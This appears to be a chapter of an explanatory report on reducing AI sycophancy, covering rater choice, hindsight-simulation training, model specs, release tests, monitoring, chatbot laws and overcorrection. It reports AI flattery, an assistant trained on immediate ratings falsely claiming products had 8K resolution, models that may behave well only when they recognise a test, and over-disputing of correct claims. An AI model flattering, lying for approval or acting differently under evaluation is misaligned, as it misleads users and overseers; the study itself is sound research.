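Public tests can help buyers who would not notice dishonesty themselves. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes a leaderboard that covers 24 leading models and 904 scenarios, including tests of honesty, manipulation and resistance to correction. The leaderboard's page, *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, lists avoiding sycophancy among the honesty tests. Such rankings influence the market only if customers check them, and a company's purchasing department is much more likely to do that than someone looking for a friendly chatbot.

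Bad publicity can reach people who never read benchmarks. Public mockery helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update within days, even though the company's usage figures had been a reason to keep it. But tactful agreement with a bad plan is much harder to ridicule than gushing praise, so bad publicity is less likely to discourage it.

Lawsuits can impose costs on a company even when most of its users are happy. Kirk and colleagues note that concern about AI products putting engagement before safety has led to lawsuits after the deaths of young users. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps and a defendant in such cases, went bankrupt in October 2026 despite its large and attached audience. The bankruptcy doesn't establish that the lawsuits were responsible or that users wanted a more honest companion, and those users can move to another app that flatters them just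 as much.

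## Ways to keep a model pleasant without losing honesty

Assistants already on the market differ widely in how often they flatter, so making a model people want to use can't require a fixed amount of flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that, without a profile of the user, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% of messages (about six) to 47.88% (nearly 1,600). Claude models had the lowest rates, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 24.3%, was near the average.

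These messages were provocations, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning modes, which might have changed the results. A Gemini model did the grading, though it showed no clear sign of favoring itself. None of this could plausibly explain a gap of nearly 48 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show what the developers of the best models did differently, but they could have intervened at several points, starting with the people who supply the ratings.

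### Choosing raters and balancing the data

If people favor answers that share their mistakes, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, developers can have strangers rather than the prompt writers rate the answers. But strangers have to guess what the user wanted, and nobody has measured how much this change would help.

Developers can also tell raters what to look for, such as whether the user's claim needed correcting. The most encouraging evidence comes from the Community Alignment dataset, whose annotators worked on a project about diverse values. When they chose among four answers, their choice was more agreeable than all three others only 5.3% of the time. However, this dataset differed from the others in its questions and answers as well as its raters, so the instructions may not explain the result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing raters from representative groups and sampling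 for diversity.

Experts can catch errors that ordinary raters miss, but they are expensive and don't always agree on what counts as sycophancy. Even the researchers who checked the automatic grader had to discuss cases they had labeled differently. A company could save its experts for questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm and be hard for a user to spot.

The remaining option at this stage is to rebalance the data. In the earlier example of a reward model that learns too broad a rule, raters favored agreement by 14 points on valid claims and correction by 6 points on invalid ones. If developers weighted both kinds of claim equally, the reward model would still favor agreement by 0.5 × 14 − 0.5 × 6 = 4 points, down from 10. The preference would disappear only if invalid claims made up 70% of the data, and the reward model would then be indifferent to agreement even when the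 user was right. Rebalancing therefore works best if the reward model can also learn to recognize invalid claims. It also can't remove a tendency that the labels don't show, like the one Blank and colleagues found in their training data.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

When users rate a conversation as it ends, their rating reflects how well they expect things to turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates the consequences of the conversation and raters see them before giving their rating. Because the consequences are simulated, nobody has to wait for them or be harmed by them.

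The difference between the two kinds of rating is a difference in whose beliefs they depend on:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[\,U(s)\,], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[\,U(s)\,]$$

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and U(s) is how well the user ends up. The user's beliefs after the conversation are b, and w is the simulation's account of the world. The assistant can raise the foresight value by making b too optimistic, but it can't influence w if the simulation never sees what the assistant wrote.

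In an invented example, a shopper insists on 8K, which the television doesn't have. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the assistant falsely claims that the television has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, the expected value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so the lie gets a higher immediate rating. If the rating comes after the simulation reveals the resolution, the lie scores −1. If the simulation is wrong one time in five, the lie scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is still below the honest answer's 0. The lie scores higher than the honest answer only if the simulation is wrong more than half the time.

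Liang and colleagues tested the method on small models that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, the assistant could see the prices and eight features of three products, while the shopper had to ask about them. Training then went through four steps:

1. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper, questioned the assistant and chose one of the products or none.
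2. It simulated the outcome, such as whether the product met the shopper's requirement.
3. Playing the rater, it compared two such experiences and picked the better one.
4. The researchers trained the assistant on 10,000 of these choices, either with a reward model or by direct preference optimization.

For comparison, they trained other assistants without the second step, so the rater judged only the conversation and the decision. They scored true usefulness as 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the purchase didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. An €800 purchase when a €600 product would have been enough scored 0.75.

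Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed true usefulness below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. Training with hindsight raised both. In one conversation, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of three products had 8K resolution when neither did. The one trained with hindsight said none of them had it.

The researchers then had 200 people use one of two trained assistants across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

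| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why this matters for oversight. A company that asked customers only at the end of the conversation would have seen a tie in ratings between an assistant that left them worse off and one that helped them. Training with hindsight also made immediate ratings more informative. The ratings rose with true usefulness for the assistant trained this way, but were not significantly related to usefulness for the other assistant.

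The study is a strong demonstration in a favorable setting, since participants found out within minutes whether a television had 8K. A useful simulation of the café owner's lease would have to predict how many customers she will get. In a family quarrel, the simulating model might also be biased toward the user, and it would then reward the agreement it was supposed to expose. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need a more adaptive method. All the training feedback came from a model rather than people, and the human participants read replies that the assistants had written in advance.

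The effect on sycophancy outside shopping was small. On a general test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 68.5%, the one trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the one trained with hindsight 66.7%.

Companies could also collect real hindsight ratings by asking users again later. A travel service could wait until after the trip to count a thumbs-up, and the café owner could rate the advice after six months. But the answers would arrive slowly, and users the assistant had misled might no longer be customers.

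### Written standards for flattery and reliance

Developers can also train a model to follow a written description of how it should behave, so that raters' tastes aren't the only guide. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to be sycophantic, but approach the problem differently.

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues treat flattery as a matter of user wellbeing. Claude should not encourage people to use it or rely on it more than is in their genuine interest, and acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so depending on Claude is fine, but it is less fine if they have said they want to become a better programmer. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell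 and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to without feeling compelled to.

OpenAI approaches flattery mainly through rules about who can change the model's behavior. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says the model may adjust some defaults, such as tone, to suit the conversation, while others, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only when someone explicitly asks. The assistant can therefore be chattier with a chatty user, but it should not change the facts it gives them.

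Anthropic's test covers more, but it requires the model to predict what a person would endorse, and a model trained on approval may overestimate how much they would endorse. OpenAI's rule is easier to check, but users who want only praise can ask for it.

A written standard won't keep a model honest if training teaches the opposite. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI says its models still depart from the Spec because training can lag behind it, contradict it or miss unusual situations, and because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. The tools for enforcing a standard can also fail, since an AI judge's rubric can accidentally reward agreement, and a penalty on agreement works only where a detector recognizes it.

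In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, the company's rules for model behavior. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the answers. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These scores cover the whole Spec, with only two or three conversations per point, so they don't measure how sycophantic a model is. The older models were also graded on rules written after their training, and the model that did the grading received the highest score. Guo and Wolfe still attribute part of the improvement to better alignment, which is plausible given the 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking.

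### Tests that can block a release

Before April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for faults such as deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. In its post-mortem on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, and "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. The promise to block launches is hardest to keep when users like the faulty model, as they did in April 2025.

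A test of whether a new model flatters users more than the old one needs enough examples. If the old model flatters on 10% of 500 test messages and the new one on 13%, chance could easily explain the difference. With 5,000 messages, it almost certainly couldn't. The test also needs a sensible limit on flattery, set as a fixed rate rather than a margin over the previous release. A company that lets each release be up to two points worse than the last could go from 10% to 20% in five releases without ever failing its own test.

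Most release tests also begin with a fresh conversation, so they can miss flattery that builds up over many messages. In a more demanding test of a different behavior, Anthropic gave newer models unfinished conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and checked whether the newer ones could recover. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. A sycophancy test could work the same way, starting after the assistant had praised the café owner's budget several times.

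A company can also keep measuring sycophancy after release. Anthropic does this as one way to judge how well Claude gives personal guidance. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company says it used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept praise proportionate and spoke frankly. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

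Claude models had the lowest rates in the 14-model comparison, so the figures for relationships and spirituality are a reason not to rely on a single test. The two measures use different definitions of sycophancy, and people discussing their faith may reasonably not want an argument. Still, data from real conversations has an advantage over release tests, where a model may behave well only because it recognizes the test.

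### Settings, instructions and reminders

Offering several personalities lets people choose the manner they like without imposing it on everyone else. Such a setting should change only tone, as OpenAI's two kinds of default require, but the Oxford experiments showed that making a model warmer can also change what it says. Companies would therefore need to run their sycophancy tests on every personality they offer, including in combination with memory. A setting can also fail because the people who most need candor may be the least likely to choose a candid personality.

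Users can also ask for disagreement directly. Many who noticed ChatGPT's flattery wrote instructions to make it more critical. In the 14-model study, models were less than half as likely to agree inappropriately when the user seemed open to disagreement as when the user seemed closed to it. The messages also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that adding a sentence asking for disagreement would have this effect. An instruction to be critical could also make an assistant invent objections, and a user who can't tell these from real ones would be no better informed.

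Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a more specific change to how models use memory, which is to summarize users' profiles differently or leave them out when a question calls for correction. In their tests, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement on factual claims from about 17% to 22%, and on claims about the nature of AI from 19% to 31%. Leaving out the profile would prevent these increases, but the profile may contain facts needed for an honest answer. For example, an assistant that doesn't know the café owner has €30,000 in savings can't warn her how quickly her losses would use them up.

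Break reminders limit how long people use an assistant but don't directly change what it writes. They would help most if long sessions themselves harm people, which the studies of heavy use suggest but don't establish. A company could test this by showing reminders to a random half of its users and following both groups for several months. It would need to measure wellbeing as well as time, since people who close one app may open another.

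### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have concentrated on crises, children and the risk that people mistake a chatbot for a human. California's companion chatbot law, signed in October 2025, requires companies to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted ways of increasing engagement, such as unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that restriction.

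New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a similar procedure for crises and regular reminders to all users that they aren't talking to a person. The disclosures in both states address one falsehood, that the chatbot is a person, and neither law as enacted stops a companion chatbot from praising a user's ruinous plan.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement and how they measure harm to children and teenagers. The inquiry collects evidence but doesn't set rules.

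China's internet regulator proposed broader limits on humanlike AI in December 2025. The draft barred providers from making emotional dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also prohibited false promises that seriously affect users' behavior, and misleading information or emotional traps that lead them to make unreasonable decisions. Of these four measures, the Chinese draft came closest to a rule about honesty.

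OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17, intended to give them a safe, age-appropriate experience.

Regulators could require companies to test for sycophancy and publish the results. This would be easier to enforce than a general ban, under which a regulator would have to decide which answers should have contradicted the user. Buyers could use the results to compare products, though a company might choose the test on which its model looked best.

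### When a model disagrees too much

Any of these remedies can make a model too quick to dispute correct claims. In an invented example, users make 1,000 claims, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong. An assistant endorses 30% of the wrong claims and disputes 1% of the right ones, so it makes 60 + 8 = 68 errors. After training against sycophancy, it endorses only 10% of the wrong claims but disputes 8% of the right ones, so it makes 20 + 64 = 84 errors. The new version might still be better, since endorsing a disastrous lease, for example, does more harm than questioning a sound one. But a test that measures only sycophancy would show a large improvement and miss the increase in disputes over correct claims.

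The 14-model comparison has this limitation because none of its messages contained a claim the researchers had labeled valid, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not count "inappropriate pushback" as inappropriate agreement. A model that disputed everything would have scored a perfect 0%. The Claude models' low rates therefore show that they rarely endorse what they shouldn't, but a separate test would be needed to measure how often they wrongly object.

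Rules against flattery can also make a model cold. One rubric in the same study, for "emotional detachment", had an AI judge reward honest assessments and mark down "unsolicited comfort". A model trained on it might tell the café owner clearly about her shortfall, but it might also be just as blunt with a grieving user and offer no comfort.

Both companies warn against overcorrection. Askell and colleagues call paternalism and moralizing disrespectful, and insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can express its concerns but should still try to fix the bug that way. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should mention the heavy regulation and write the plan without demanding an ethical justification.

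Developers can test for both errors by changing only the facts. In one version of the café owner's message, she would still have 60 customers a day, too few to cover her rent and wages. In the other, she would have 120, leaving €5,400 a month after those expenses. The assistant passes only if it objects to the first budget and accepts the arithmetic of the second, so an assistant that always agrees or always objects would fail.
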